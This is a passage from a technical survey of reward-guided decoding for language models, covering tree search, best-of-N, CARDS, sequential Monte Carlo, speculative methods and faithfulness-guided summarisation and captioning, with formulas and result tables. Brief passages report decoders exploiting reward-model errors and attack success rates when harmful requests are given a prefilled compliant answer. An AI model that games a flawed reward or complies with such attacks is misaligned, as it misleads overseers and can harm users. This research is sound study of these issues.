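- The hybrid version scores before the merge at the first symbol and after it at the rest. At the first symbol there is only one partial code to extend, so the extra cost is small.

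Scoring before the merge gave the best results but was the slowest. The hybrid was nearly as good, with about the same delay as scoring after the merge. The first symbol matters most here because every later choice depends on it.

Kuaishou then tested, on live traffic for two weeks, a version guided by predicted clicks. The click-through rate rose by 0.39% and viewing time by 0.69% compared with the existing system. The gains are small, but they were measured on real users, whereas most results for guided decoding come from a model that scores the output. Item codes are much shorter than ordinary text, though, so scoring early at one position may help less with an essay.

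### When deeper search helps

Search is most useful when the final score is reliable. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, reports frequent gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer or run the code. In open-ended writing, search usually adds little to a good ordinary decoding method. The survey also finds that search helps little on easy or short problems, and that the gains are small for the computation used when most of it goes to checking.

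A larger search can make the output worse if the expert is flawed. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), another survey, attributes this to a mismatch between the texts the reward model was trained on and those the language model writes. Suppose one continuation in 1,000 is nonsense that the expert scores above every good text. If the decoder picks the best of 10 continuations, it has about a 1% chance of returning nonsense. The chance rises to about 10% with 100 continuations and 63% with 1,000. Tree search may find such nonsense sooner, because it keeps returning to branches that have scored well. Experiments on over-optimisation show the same pattern with real reward models.

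Inaccurate scores for unfinished text can mislead a search, even when the scores for finished text are reliable. Liu, Cohen and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained by PPO, with responses of up to 256 tokens. Ordinary decoding earned an average reward of 1.718. Tree search raised it to 1.753 with the value model but lowered it to 1.700 with the reward model, even though the same reward model graded the responses. The reward model had learned to judge complete responses, and its scores for partial ones misled the search. On the sentiment task, with texts of at most 20 tokens, using the reward model instead of the value model lowered the result by only 6 points.

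Comparing methods at equal computation is a stricter test than comparing them with greedy decoding. *$S^3$* (2026) makes this comparison with the diffusion language model LLaDA, giving every search method the computation of eight drafts. On MATH-500, a single draft solved 25.6% of the problems. Lookahead without a reward reached 26.2%, and using the reward to choose among eight separate drafts reached 26.4%. Lookahead and reward together reached 30.2%, so most of the gain came from combining them. But a majority vote over eight separate drafts, with no reward, reached 28.2%, only ten problems fewer than the full search. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the vote beat the search, 79.3% to 77.9%.

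## Choosing among sampled segments and whole drafts

Tree search uses most of its computation on trial text that the decoder discards. A simpler approach is to have the base model write the next stretch of text several times, score each version and keep one. The stretch is one token in RAD, a segment of up to 32 tokens in CARDS, a fixed-length block in blockwise Controlled Decoding, one step of a solution in speculative methods, and the whole response in best-of-N.

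Shorter segments make good combinations easier to find. Suppose a response has ten parts and the base model writes each part well half the time. The chance that at least one of four full drafts has ten good parts is 0.4%. If the decoder instead picks the best of four versions of each part, it generates the same number of tokens and gets ten good parts 52% of the time. But this only works if the expert can recognise a good part before the rest exists, which is easier with longer segments.

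### How far best-of-N moves the output

Best-of-N has no guidance weight, so the number of drafts sets the strength of the steering. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's possible responses that score no higher than a given one. For a single draft, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N drafts, it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the KL divergence from the base model is

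$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 for 4 drafts, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. It assumes that no response is likely enough to turn up twice. When responses repeat, the divergence is smaller, and it is zero for any N if the model always writes the same answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an upper bound in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024).

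### Blockwise Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues also used their value model, which predicts the average final reward from a prefix, to choose among blocks of M tokens. The base model generates K candidate blocks, the value model scores them, and the decoder keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats. A user can start reading after the first block is chosen, whereas best-of-N has to finish every draft before it can show anything.

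The bound on the KL divergence now applies to each block, so the total is at most the number of blocks times $(\log K - (K-1)/K)$. For three blocks with K = 6, the bound is 2.88, close to the 2.93 for best-of-50. Mudgal and colleagues found that when the reward was the length of the reply, blockwise decoding with K = 6 matched best-of-50 on both length and estimated divergence.

The results were weaker when the aim was a helpful and harmless reply, which is harder to measure than length. With a larger language model as judge, token-level guidance improved little on the other methods, while blockwise decoding improved on them substantially. Neither matched best-of-N at the same KL divergence. One likely reason is that best-of-N ranks finished drafts with the reward model itself, which agreed with human preferences on 71% of test pairs. The value models trained from it agreed on only 63%, even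 when they scored complete responses.

Longer blocks gave a better trade-off between win rate and divergence. Mudgal and colleagues did not go beyond 32 tokens per block because the savings over best-of-N would disappear. They also applied blockwise decoding to a model already trained with DPO. With K = 8, this did about as well as blockwise decoding on the original model with K = 32, so some prior training can replace a lot of sampling.

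### CARDS: stopping where the model is uncertain

A fixed-length block can end in the middle of a phrase, where an ordinary reward model's score means little. CARDS, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, ends a segment where the base model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The idea is that a model is usually confident in the middle of a phrase and less so at the start of a new one.

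An ordinary reward model then scores the text so far, including the new segment. If the reward $r$ is above a threshold $\tau$, the decoder keeps the segment. Otherwise it keeps it with probability

$$e^{\beta(r-\tau)}$$

and, if it rejects the segment, samples another from the same point. At β = 2, a segment that scores 0.5 below the threshold has a 37% chance of surviving.

If $\tau$ were the highest reward any segment could get, this would be exact rejection sampling, and the accepted segments would follow the base model's distribution reweighted by $e^{\beta r}$. But if typical segments scored 3 points below that maximum, the decoder would need about 400 attempts per accepted segment at β = 2. CARDS sets the threshold lower and raises it as the response grows. The lower threshold makes the method practical, but CARDS then treats all segments above it as equally good.

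Li and colleagues tested whether stopping at uncertain tokens makes the reward model more reliable. On the HH-RLHF conversations, the model's accuracy on these partial texts was closer to its accuracy on full responses than it was with the other methods they tried. Rashid and colleagues found accuracy near chance on partial summaries, but they cut the summaries at fixed percentages of their length, so the choice of where to cut may matter.

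The next table compares methods on HH-RLHF, with LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B as base models. Time is in minutes per 100 responses. "Reward" is the score from the model that guided the text, and GPT-4 rated the responses separately. TreeBoN, another segment-level method, combines best-of-N with a tree search.

| Method | LLaMA: time | Reward | GPT-4 | Mistral: time | Reward | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
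| Unguided | – | 5.80 | 5.26 | – | 5.05 | 7.05 |
| PPO (trained) | – | 6.10 | 5.76 | – | 6.59 | 7.38 |
| Best-of-N | 235 | 7.65 | 5.80 | 237 | 7.61 | 7.45 |
| ARGS | 239 | 7.85 | 5.82 | 244 | 8.85 | 7.57 |
| TreeBoN | 96 | 7.89 | 6.05 | 63 | 9.46 | 7.58 |
| CARDS | 76 | 8.30 | 6.28 | 48 | 12.49 | 7.65 |

CARDS has the highest scores and the shortest times, but both advantages are smaller than they look. On Mistral, its reward is 3 points higher than TreeBoN's, but its GPT-4 rating is only 0.07 higher. Calculated from the times, CARDS and best-of-N both generate about 18 tokens per second, which suggests that best-of-N wrote its 20 drafts one after another. A server could write those drafts in parallel, whereas Li and colleagues acknowledge that segments of varying length are hard to batch.

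CARDS also did little to stop harmful answers. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 100% to 93% with LLaMA and from 71% to 63% with Mistral.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Blockwise decoding and CARDS keep one partial text after each segment. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps K partial texts, called particles, and resamples them to favour the promising ones. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) guides this process with learned "twist" functions. The ideal twist of a prefix is $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the prefix's soft value.

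In its basic form, the procedure works like this:

1. The base model adds one token to each of the K texts.
2. The decoder gives each text a weight, which is its new twist divided by its twist before the token. A weight above 1 means that the token improved the text's prospects.
3. The decoder draws K texts from the current set at random, in proportion to their weights. It can draw the same text more than once, so good texts multiply and poor ones tend to disappear.
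4. At the final token, the true value of $e^{\beta r}$ replaces the twist in the weight. The decoder draws one finished text in proportion to these last weights.

This made-up example has four copies of "The book was", and the aim is a positive review. The twist is the probability that the finished review will be positive, which was 0.5 before the new word was added.

| New word | New twist | Weight | Chance in each draw | Expected copies |
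|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| long | 0.40 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8 |
| fine | 0.60 | 1.2 | 30% | 1.2 |
| wonderful | 0.95 | 1.9 | 47.5% | 1.9 |

A greedy decoder would keep only "wonderful". Sequential Monte Carlo instead approximates the whole reweighted distribution, which is also the optimum of PPO's objective. Suppose half of the base model's reviews praise the plot and earn a reward of 1.0, and the other half praise the characters and earn 0.6. At β = 1, the reweighted distribution contains 60% plot reviews and 40% character reviews, and sequential Monte Carlo approaches these shares as K grows. Best-of-10 would return a plot review 99.9% of the time.

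Using the true reward in the last step also corrects errors in the twists. Token-level guidance with inaccurate values samples from the wrong distribution however much computation it uses, while sequential Monte Carlo gets closer to the right one as the number of particles increases. The weights give an estimate of how often the base model would produce a given kind of text without guidance, which is useful for studying rare harmful outputs.

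Zhao and colleagues train the twists by contrast, raising them for beginnings of texts drawn from the target distribution and lowering them for beginnings that are likely under the current twists. Texts from the target may be very rare, so the method can use sequential Monte Carlo to find approximate examples and weight them by the true reward.

The main test used a small model trained on children's stories. The goal was to sample only those of the model's stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Such stories can take hundreds of thousands of ordinary samples to find. Drawing full stories from the base model and weighting them at the end generally found none. Resampling with learned twists came close to the exact distribution, but only with many particles.

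A third version used the twists to choose each token, as in ordinary guided decoding. It needed far fewer particles, and resampling made no noticeable difference. So in this test, the benefit came mostly from guiding each token with good values, and resampling mattered only when the base model proposed tokens without guidance.

The training method affected the quality of those values. On a related toxicity task, text guided by the contrastive twists had a KL divergence of 1.11 from the target, compared with 3.24 for twists trained as in FUDGE and 0.98 for a PPO-trained model. When the task was to write 15 tokens leading into a given ending, the contrastive twists did much worse than a model trained directly on examples from the target, with a divergence of 23.9 compared with 13.3.

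### When every particle is a copy

Resampling can make all the particles identical. If one of 16 particles holds 97% of the total weight, there is a 61% chance that all 16 draws will pick it. The particles then share the same beginning and can differ only in the tokens they add later. If that beginning had a high weight only because the twist was wrong, the decoder has no other beginning to continue from.

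This happens gradually even when all the weights are equal. With 16 equally weighted particles, each has about a 36% chance of leaving no copy in one round of resampling. After roughly 30 rounds, all the survivors typically descend from a single text. A decoder that resampled at every token of a 500-token response would therefore end with 16 texts that differ only in about the last 30 tokens, so choosing among them would make little difference.

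A common remedy is to resample only when the weights become very unequal. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals K when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single text has all the weight. In the book example it is 2.8 out of 4, so a decoder that resamples only below 2 would keep all four texts and carry their weights forward. Zhao and colleagues found that this rule and resampling at every token gave similar results, but their texts were short. Other researchers have used sequential Monte Carlo to keep a model's explanations faithful to its decisions, where losing alternatives in this way would matter too.

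### Drafting with a smaller model

Sampling many segments from a large model takes a lot of compute, so some methods use a small model for most of the writing. Ordinary speculative decoding, the draft-and-check method Mitchell and colleagues used for emulated fine-tuning, already does this. But its output follows the large model's distribution exactly, so it rejects good drafts that the large model would have been unlikely to write.

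Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, drop the requirement of an exact match. In their method, RSD, the small model drafts one step of a solution. A process reward model, trained to judge individual steps, then scores the draft from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.7, the decoder keeps the step. Otherwise the large model writes a replacement, which the decoder keeps without scoring.

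The table shows the results with 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. The average covers six tests of mathematics and science.

| Method | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 72B model alone | 85.6% | 71.8% |
| Speculative decoding, 7B and 72B | 84.8% | 71.1% |
| Best-of-64, 7B | 86.2% | 68.5% |
| Majority vote of 64 answers, 7B | 88.0% | 69.8% |
| RSD, 7B and 72B | 88.0% | 72.7% |

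RSD used about 4.4 times less computation than the 72B model alone on MATH500. This saving is better established than the gain of about one point in average accuracy. Much of the saving comes from easy questions. In a smaller setup, with a 1.5B draft model and a 7B large model, the draft model completed 48% of the questions without the large model's help.

RSD did less well outside mathematics. Liao and colleagues had no process reward model for general writing, so they scored each paragraph with an ordinary reward model. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, RSD won 18.9% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the small model and 24.5% for the large one.

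A fixed threshold also doesn't account for whether the large model would do better. *Arbitrage* (2025) points out that many replacements use a lot of compute and improve little, especially when a step is hard for both models. It proposes calling the large model only when its step is likely to score higher than the drafted step.

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, object that RSD guarantees only an expected reward at least as high as the small model's. Their method, GSI, aims for the large model's distribution reweighted by the reward. The small model drafts n versions of a step, and each gets the adjusted score

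$$\tilde r = r + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}}$$

where the two probabilities are those that the models give to the whole step. The large model can compute its probability in one pass, which is much faster than writing the step. GSI then picks a draft at random in proportion to $e^{\beta \tilde r}$. If its adjusted score is below 0.5, the large model writes n new versions and GSI chooses among those by reward.

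With β = 20, the setting used in the experiments, a step loses 0.1 from its score if it is 7.4 times less likely under the large model than under the small one. This adjustment corrects for the small model's biases, but it can also lead to a correct step being rejected because its wording is unlikely under the large model.

Geuter and colleagues prove that their sampling rule, without the threshold, gets arbitrarily close to the optimum if n is large enough, but the proof doesn't help at practical values of n. At β = 20, with rewards up to 1, guaranteeing a KL divergence below 0.69 requires more than $10^{17}$ drafts per step, and the experiments used at most 256.

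The experiments are better evidence. GSI was more accurate than RSD on mathematics and science problems, and came close to the results of sampling every step from the large model. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and 16 drafts per step, GSI produced 51% more steps per second than the large model alone with the same number of drafts, and its accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. RSD was even faster, but it accepted 95% to 98% of the drafts, so its accuracy was close to the small model's. However, Geuter and colleagues reused RSD's threshold of 0.7 with a different reward model, and RSD might have done better with a threshold tuned to that model.

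### Getting past what the base model proposes

In all these methods, the expert can only choose among texts that the base model proposes. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it is under the base model. If the base model writes a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, 64 drafts have only a 6% chance of containing one. Choosing segment by segment helps if each good part is reasonably common, but it can't produce a part that the base model almost never writes.

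A comparison in the RSD paper shows this limit. On its own, a 1.5B model solved 73.8% of MATH500 problems. Choosing the best of eight versions of each step raised this to 75.8%, and choosing from 16 added only another 0.2 points. When a 7B model rewrote the rejected steps instead, accuracy reached 82.6%.

In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) try to get past the limit without a larger model. Their method, GGRO, uses the reward model to suggest tokens as well as to score them. For each token in the vocabulary, the gradient of the reward estimates how much the score would change if that token were at a given position. The base model may assign the suggested token a very low probability.

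1. The base model writes until the entropy of its next-token probabilities passes a threshold.
2. GGRO inserts the token with the best estimate at that position, and the base model continues from it to the next uncertain point.
3. GGRO repeats this a few times, using the latest version of the segment to compute a new gradient.
4. The reward model scores the versions, and GGRO keeps the best.

Lin and Zhang tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the safety test, the attacker supplied a harmful request and the beginning of a compliant answer, which makes the base model unlikely to refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult exam questions, and the last column gives the time for 100 of them.

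| Method | Successful attacks | Helpfulness | MMLU-Pro | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% | – |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 8.12 | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 8.41 | 50.3% | 528 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 8.75 | 54.0% | 367 |

Without the gradient, GGRO becomes best-of-N over segments, and the attack success rate rises from 26% to 38%. This fits the idea that the gradient helps produce text that the base model rarely samples. Removing the gradient lowers MMLU-Pro accuracy by only about one point, so ordinary sampling was already producing most of the good answers there. GGRO refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64 and 6.0% without guidance.

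GGRO also seemed less prone than best-of-N to exploiting the reward model's mistakes. As best-of-N used more drafts on MMLU-Pro, its reward kept rising but its accuracy eventually fell. GGRO's accuracy kept improving as Lin and Zhang increased the number of versions per segment to eight. Best-of-N went up to 48 full drafts, however, so GGRO's accuracy might also fall with a larger search.

GGRO still depends on the base model, which writes everything except the inserted tokens, about 10% of the response at the recommended threshold. The gradient can also be misleading, because it predicts the effect of a new word without running the reward model on that word. With Llama 3.2 3B and a weaker reward model, attacks succeeded 59.4% of the time under GGRO and 60.5% under CARDS, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

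## Keeping the output faithful to its source

An expert that judges faithfulness has to compare the text with its source, while one that judges tone or politeness needs only the text. This comparison is hard to make when a sentence is unfinished. For example, "She later moved to" may end with a city named in the source article or with one that the base model made up.

### Summaries

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, let the base model finish the summary before scoring it. Their main base model was BART-large, which has 406 million parameters and had already learned to summarise news. For each of the five most likely next tokens, BART writes the rest of the summary greedily, and a faithfulness metric compares the result with the article. The score of a token is

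$$f(s,v) = \log P(s,v \mid x) + \beta \max_{c}\, h(s,v,c;\,x)$$

where $x$ is the article, $s$ the summary so far, $v$ the candidate token and $c$ a rollout. A greedy rollout gives only one $c$, so the maximum matters only if the decoder tries several. The rule has the same form as in NeuroLogic A\*esque decoding, with faithfulness in place of required words.

For $h$, Wan and colleagues used BS-Fact, which uses vectors from a language model to match each token in the summary with the most similar token in the article, then averages the similarities. The scores are close together, with averages between about 0.88 and 0.95, so β has to be large. They used 25 for CNN/DM, a set of news articles with several-sentence summaries, and 55 for XSum, which has single-sentence summaries. At β = 55, a difference of 0.01 in BS-Fact changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of 1.7.

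The rollouts have to run to the end because the available metrics are designed to score whole summaries. Wan and colleagues tested this with greedy decoding and measured errors with DAE, a separate classifier for unsupported statements. On CNN/DM, DAE found errors in 8.15% of cases without guidance, 8.19% when BS-Fact scored only the text generated so far, and 5.70% with full rollouts. On XSum, the figures were 65.4%, 64.1% and 60.5%.

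The next table gives the main XSum results. "Ranking" is a method that needs less compute: it writes ten summaries by beam search and picks the one with the best weighted mix of four faithfulness metrics. FactCC is another error-detecting classifier, and higher scores are better. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary. The last two columns show people's ratings of summaries of 200 articles. The informativeness score is the percentage of times they chose a method's summary as the most informative of five, minus the percentage of times they chose it as the least.

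| Method | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE errors | ROUGE-L | No factual error (human) | Informativeness (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 88.6 | 21.0 | 76.2% | 31.2 | 32.0% | −20.5 |
| Greedy | 89.3 | 23.5 | 65.4% | 36.2 | 45.0% | 3.0 |
| Beam search | 89.5 | 23.0 | 63.5% | 37.1 | 43.5% | 1.8 |
| Beam search, ranking | 89.8 | 40.1 | 51.5% | 36.4 | 49.5% | 1.0 |
| Beam search, lookahead | 90.8 | 23.4 | 50.0% | 35.3 | 56.5% | 17.7 |

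Lookahead raised the number of error-free summaries from 87 to 113 out of 200, a larger increase than chance would easily explain. The 14-summary gap between lookahead and ranking is less certain. On CNN/DM, 98% of the beam-search summaries were already error-free, which left almost no room for improvement, and lookahead produced only one more error-free summary out of 200.

Informativeness also improved, which is surprising because the easiest way to avoid errors is to say less. On CNN/DM, the score rose from 8.5 to 31.0. Raters agreed only weakly on informativeness, but the method led the others by a wide margin on both datasets. ROUGE-L still fell. Wan and colleagues point to earlier research that found unsupported details in more than 70% of the reference summaries, so a summary that omits such details overlaps less with them.

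Another easy way to be faithful is to copy sentences from the article, and the lookahead summaries copied somewhat more. On the 200 XSum articles, a measure of how far the wording departs from the source fell by a relative 7%, while human-rated faithfulness rose by 30%. Adding that measure to $h$, with a quarter of the weight, made the wording somewhat more original again but slightly reduced faithfulness.

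### Training the lookahead into the model

Lookahead took 33 hours to summarise the XSum test set of about 11,000 articles on one GPU, and around 70 hours for CNN/DM. Beam search took about four. Wan and colleagues therefore used the slow decoder as a teacher. It wrote summaries for the training articles, and a new copy of BART learned from these and the original references together, with the loss

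$$L = L_{\text{reference}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{teacher}}$$

and λ = 1. Each term is the usual loss for predicting the next token of a given text. The student then writes greedily, with no expert.

| XSum | DAE errors | BS-Fact | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, trained only on references | 65.4% | 89.3 | 0.39 |
| Lookahead teacher | 52.5% | 90.5 | 3.00 |
| Student, greedy | 58.0% | 90.0 | 0.49 |

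The student takes about a sixth as long as the teacher and keeps a little over half of the teacher's improvement. This teacher was slightly less faithful than the lookahead decoder in the earlier table. Generating the training summaries beforehand took ten hours on eight GPUs, and training the student took about five more.

Wan and colleagues tried using each student as the teacher for the next. They used the less compute-intensive ranking method, choosing among the beam-search summaries by BS-Fact alone. The second student was more faithful than the original teacher on all four metrics, and by the fifth student, DAE errors had fallen to 45.9%. But ROUGE-L fell in every round, from 36.6 to 33.6, and no people rated the students' summaries. The later rounds may therefore have improved the summaries or merely trained the model to score well on BS-Fact.

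### Backtracking instead of looking ahead

A decoder can also backtrack when it detects signs of hallucination. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* that a partial sentence can leave a model with no faithful way to finish it. If the source describes life with a dog but mentions no place, "I live in" forces the model to invent one. Even the most likely place name then has a low probability. In summaries where people had marked the invented passages, the first invented token had an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for ordinary tokens.

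Their method, CoBa, deletes a token whose probability is below a threshold (also 0.2 for one of the two models tested) and tries another. If no alternative passes, it also deletes the preceding token, so "in" is replaced by "with" and the sentence can end "with my dog". A second version, CoBa-d, also rejects tokens whose vectors are far from those of every source token. Neither version needs an expert model. If the number of steps reaches ten times the maximum summary length, the decoder switches to greedy decoding, which happened in fewer than 3% of cases at moderate thresholds.

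Liu and colleagues compared CoBa with the lookahead method of Wan's team on 5,000 articles from the Newsroom news dataset, using Flan-T5 XL as the base model. They also tried running lookahead at only some tokens. AlignScore is a trained model that estimates how well a source supports a text.

| Method | AlignScore | FactCC | BS-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.919 |
| Lookahead every 8 tokens | 0.768 | 0.607 | 0.920 |
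| Lookahead every 4 tokens | 0.774 | 0.607 | 0.922 |
| Lookahead every 2 tokens | 0.811 | 0.662 | 0.931 |
| Lookahead at every token | 0.816 | 0.662 | 0.933 |
| CoBa | 0.821 | 0.674 | 0.923 |
| CoBa-d | 0.865 | 0.709 | 0.926 |

Looking ahead at every second token needs about half the rollouts and keeps 90% of the improvement in AlignScore, but looking ahead at every eighth token keeps almost none of it. This is probably because an invented name or number depends on the choice made at one or two particular tokens, and a decoder that checks one token in eight usually misses those tokens.

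Lookahead at every token took 108 hours for the 5,000 summaries, or 78 seconds each. CoBa was more than ten times faster and scored higher on AlignScore and FactCC. On XSum and CNN/DM, full lookahead scored slightly higher than plain CoBa, but CoBa-d had the highest AlignScore. The gains were smaller with LLaMA, whose score on Newsroom rose only from 0.701 to 0.729 with CoBa-d. All these scores come from automatic metrics.

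The probability test can't catch an error the model is confident about. One article called a football club only "Scunthorpe", and greedy decoding wrote "Scunthorpe United". CoBa-d removed "United". The removal is correct under the definition of faithfulness but doesn't help the reader, since the club's name is Scunthorpe United.

### Structured data

Turning a table or database entry into prose should be easier to check, because the source is a short list of facts. The facts in WebNLG, a standard test, are triples, such as a ship's name, the word "length" and a number of millimetres. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, guide a small BART model with a classifier they call a critic. It estimates the probability that the text so far matches the data. The score of a candidate token is

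$$\log P(v \mid s,x) + \beta_i \log P(\text{match} \mid s,v,x), \qquad \beta_i = \beta \cdot \min(i/5,\,1)$$

for the $i$-th token of the text. This is FUDGE's rule with a guidance weight. The weight rises over the first five tokens because the critic is unreliable when it has only a word or two to go on. Unlike FUDGE's classifier, the critic only checks whether the text has already gone wrong. It learns from unfinished texts, as RAD's expert does, so it needs no rollouts.

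The training data already contain correct texts, and every prefix of one is a positive example. Lango and Dušek had to make the errors themselves. They tried five ways, illustrated here for a ship called the A-Rosa Luna, which is 125.8 metres long:

| Critic | How the errors are made | Example labelled as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace the last word of a correct prefix with a random word from another text | "The A-Rosa operated" |
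| 2 | Put in a random word or sentence and keep going, so that later prefixes contain the error too | "The Cruises Luna is" |
| 3 | Add a likely next word from a language model that hasn't seen the data | "The A-Rosa Luna powers" |
| 4 | Add a likely next word from the base model, which has seen the data | "The A-Rosa Luna is supplied" |
| 5 | Let the base model describe the data, and use every prefix from the point where it departs from the reference | "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long" |

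The last example is true and counts as an error only because the reference mentions the engine before the length. Critics 4 and 5 therefore learn to reject some correct text, which probably explains why they did worst. A program can't tell the base model's own mistakes from harmless rewording by comparing them with a single reference, even though those mistakes seem like the most realistic training material.

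In the results table below, "Consistent" is the score from an automatic check of whether the text agrees with the data. OpenDialKG is a set of conversations in which each remark comes with the facts it expresses. For the last column, five language researchers checked 100 WebNLG outputs from each system for major unsupported facts, without knowing which system wrote them.

| Critic | Accuracy on its own test data | Consistent, WebNLG | Consistent, OpenDialKG | Major invented facts |
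|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.841 | 0.748 | 40% |
| 1 | 96.9% | 0.855 | 0.796 | 30% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 0.868 | 0.754 | 29% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 0.859 | 0.713 | 29% |
| 4 | 92.0% | 0.834 | 0.739 | 37% |
| 5 | 92.9% | 0.839 | 0.712 | 37% |

Critics 3 and 5 classify their own test data about equally well, but one removes more than a quarter of the major errors and the other removes hardly any. Accuracy on synthetic errors is therefore a poor basis for choosing an expert. With 100 texts per system, a drop from 40% to 30% could be partly due to chance. The drop is more convincing because three critics show it and because it was larger, at 20 points, for inputs with five or more facts, where there is more to get wrong.

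Lango and Dušek used weak guidance, setting β to 0.25 on WebNLG, so a token with a match probability of 0.1 is down-weighted by only a factor of 1.7 relative to one with 0.9. Critic 1 changed two-thirds of the texts, typically by a few words, and reduced the share of texts with omissions from 25% to 20%. Critic 2 left that share about the same, at 27%. Consistency also improved with beam search, from 0.852 to 0.886 with critic 1 and to 0.898 with critic 2.

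Even with the critic, almost three texts in ten contained a major error. The critic scores only the five most likely tokens, and raising that number to 15 changed little. Lango and Dušek acknowledge that the critic slows decoding, and caching doesn't help because the critic is bidirectional.

### Images

A caption is unfaithful if it mentions something that isn't in the picture, but an accurate caption can still leave most of the picture out. Precision is the share of objects mentioned in the caption that are in the picture, and recall is the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* uses a separate reward for each, so a user can choose the balance between them.

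The precision reward comes from PaliGemma, a model with 3 billion parameters that reads images and text. It learned from pairs of captions in which the preferred one has fewer invented details. The recall reward needed no training. An object detector lists what is in the image, a language tool picks out the nouns in the caption, and the reward is the number of nouns that match a detected object, divided by the number of detected objects. The combined score is

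$$w\, r_{\text{precision}} + (1-w)\, r_{\text{recall}}$$

The method, MRGD, picks the best of 30 versions of each sentence in turn. It works like blockwise Controlled Decoding, but each block is a whole sentence, so the reward models never score text that breaks off mid-word.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, on COCO and AMBER, two benchmarks that list the objects in each image. COCO's images contain about twice as many detectable objects as AMBER's.

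| Decoding | COCO: precision | Recall | AMBER: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, unguided | 85.0% | 81.3% | 92.4% | 49.3% |
| MRGD, w = 1 | 95.5% | 76.0% | 96.6% | 52.4% |
| MRGD, w = 0.75 | 95.2% | 76.8% | 96.8% | 56.7% |
| MRGD, w = 0.5 | 94.7% | 78.6% | 95.6% | 60.8% |
| MRGD, w = 0.25 | 92.3% | 81.6% | 93.5% | 63.8% |
| MRGD, w = 0 | 75.8% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 64.3% |

At w = 0.25, guided captions on COCO mention as many real objects as unguided captions and about half as many invented ones. On AMBER, every setting except w = 0 improves both precision and recall. Adjusting w gives quite fine control over most of its range, but lowering it from 0.25 to 0 on COCO gains less than 4 points of recall and loses more than 16 points of precision.

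The recall reward doesn't penalise naming objects that aren't in the image, so using it alone favours captions with many nouns. It also counts matching nouns, so two names for the same object can both raise the score. For a picture of an otter beside two frisbees, greedy decoding described a brown bear. With w = 1, the caption mentioned an otter and two circular objects. With w = 0, it mentioned an otter, a frisbee, a "Frisbee golf ball disc" and a small boat that wasn't in the picture.

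Wider search improves both precision and recall. On one A100 GPU, greedy decoding took 1.35 seconds per caption and invented 15.1% of the objects it mentioned. With w = 1, choosing among ten versions of each sentence lowered that share to 5.8% but took 6.8 seconds, and choosing among 30 lowered it to 4.5% but took 14.8 seconds. Choosing among five versions of each sentence gave fewer invented objects than choosing among 30 complete captions, so checking every sentence required much less sampling.

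Eight fine-tuned versions of LLaVA, mostly trained on preference pairs, invented between 5.4% and 16.1% of the objects they mentioned on COCO, compared with 4.5% for MRGD. Most of these figures come from other papers, several of which don't make the decoding method clear. The comparison is also incomplete because a model can raise its precision by mentioning fewer objects, and only two of the eight have a recall figure for COCO. The comparison is fairer on AMBER, where mDPO, a form of DPO for models that read images, has the same recall as MRGD at w = 1 (52.4%) but invents 4.4% of the objects it mentions, compared with 3.4% for MRGD.

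Two other decoding methods did less well. Visual contrastive decoding, which uses no reward, had a hallucination rate of 15.8% on COCO, slightly higher than greedy decoding. CLIP-guided decoding, which scores sentences with a general model for matching images to text, had a rate of 9.5% at a recall of 80.1%. Prompting the model to describe only what it can verify lowered the rate only to 13.5%.

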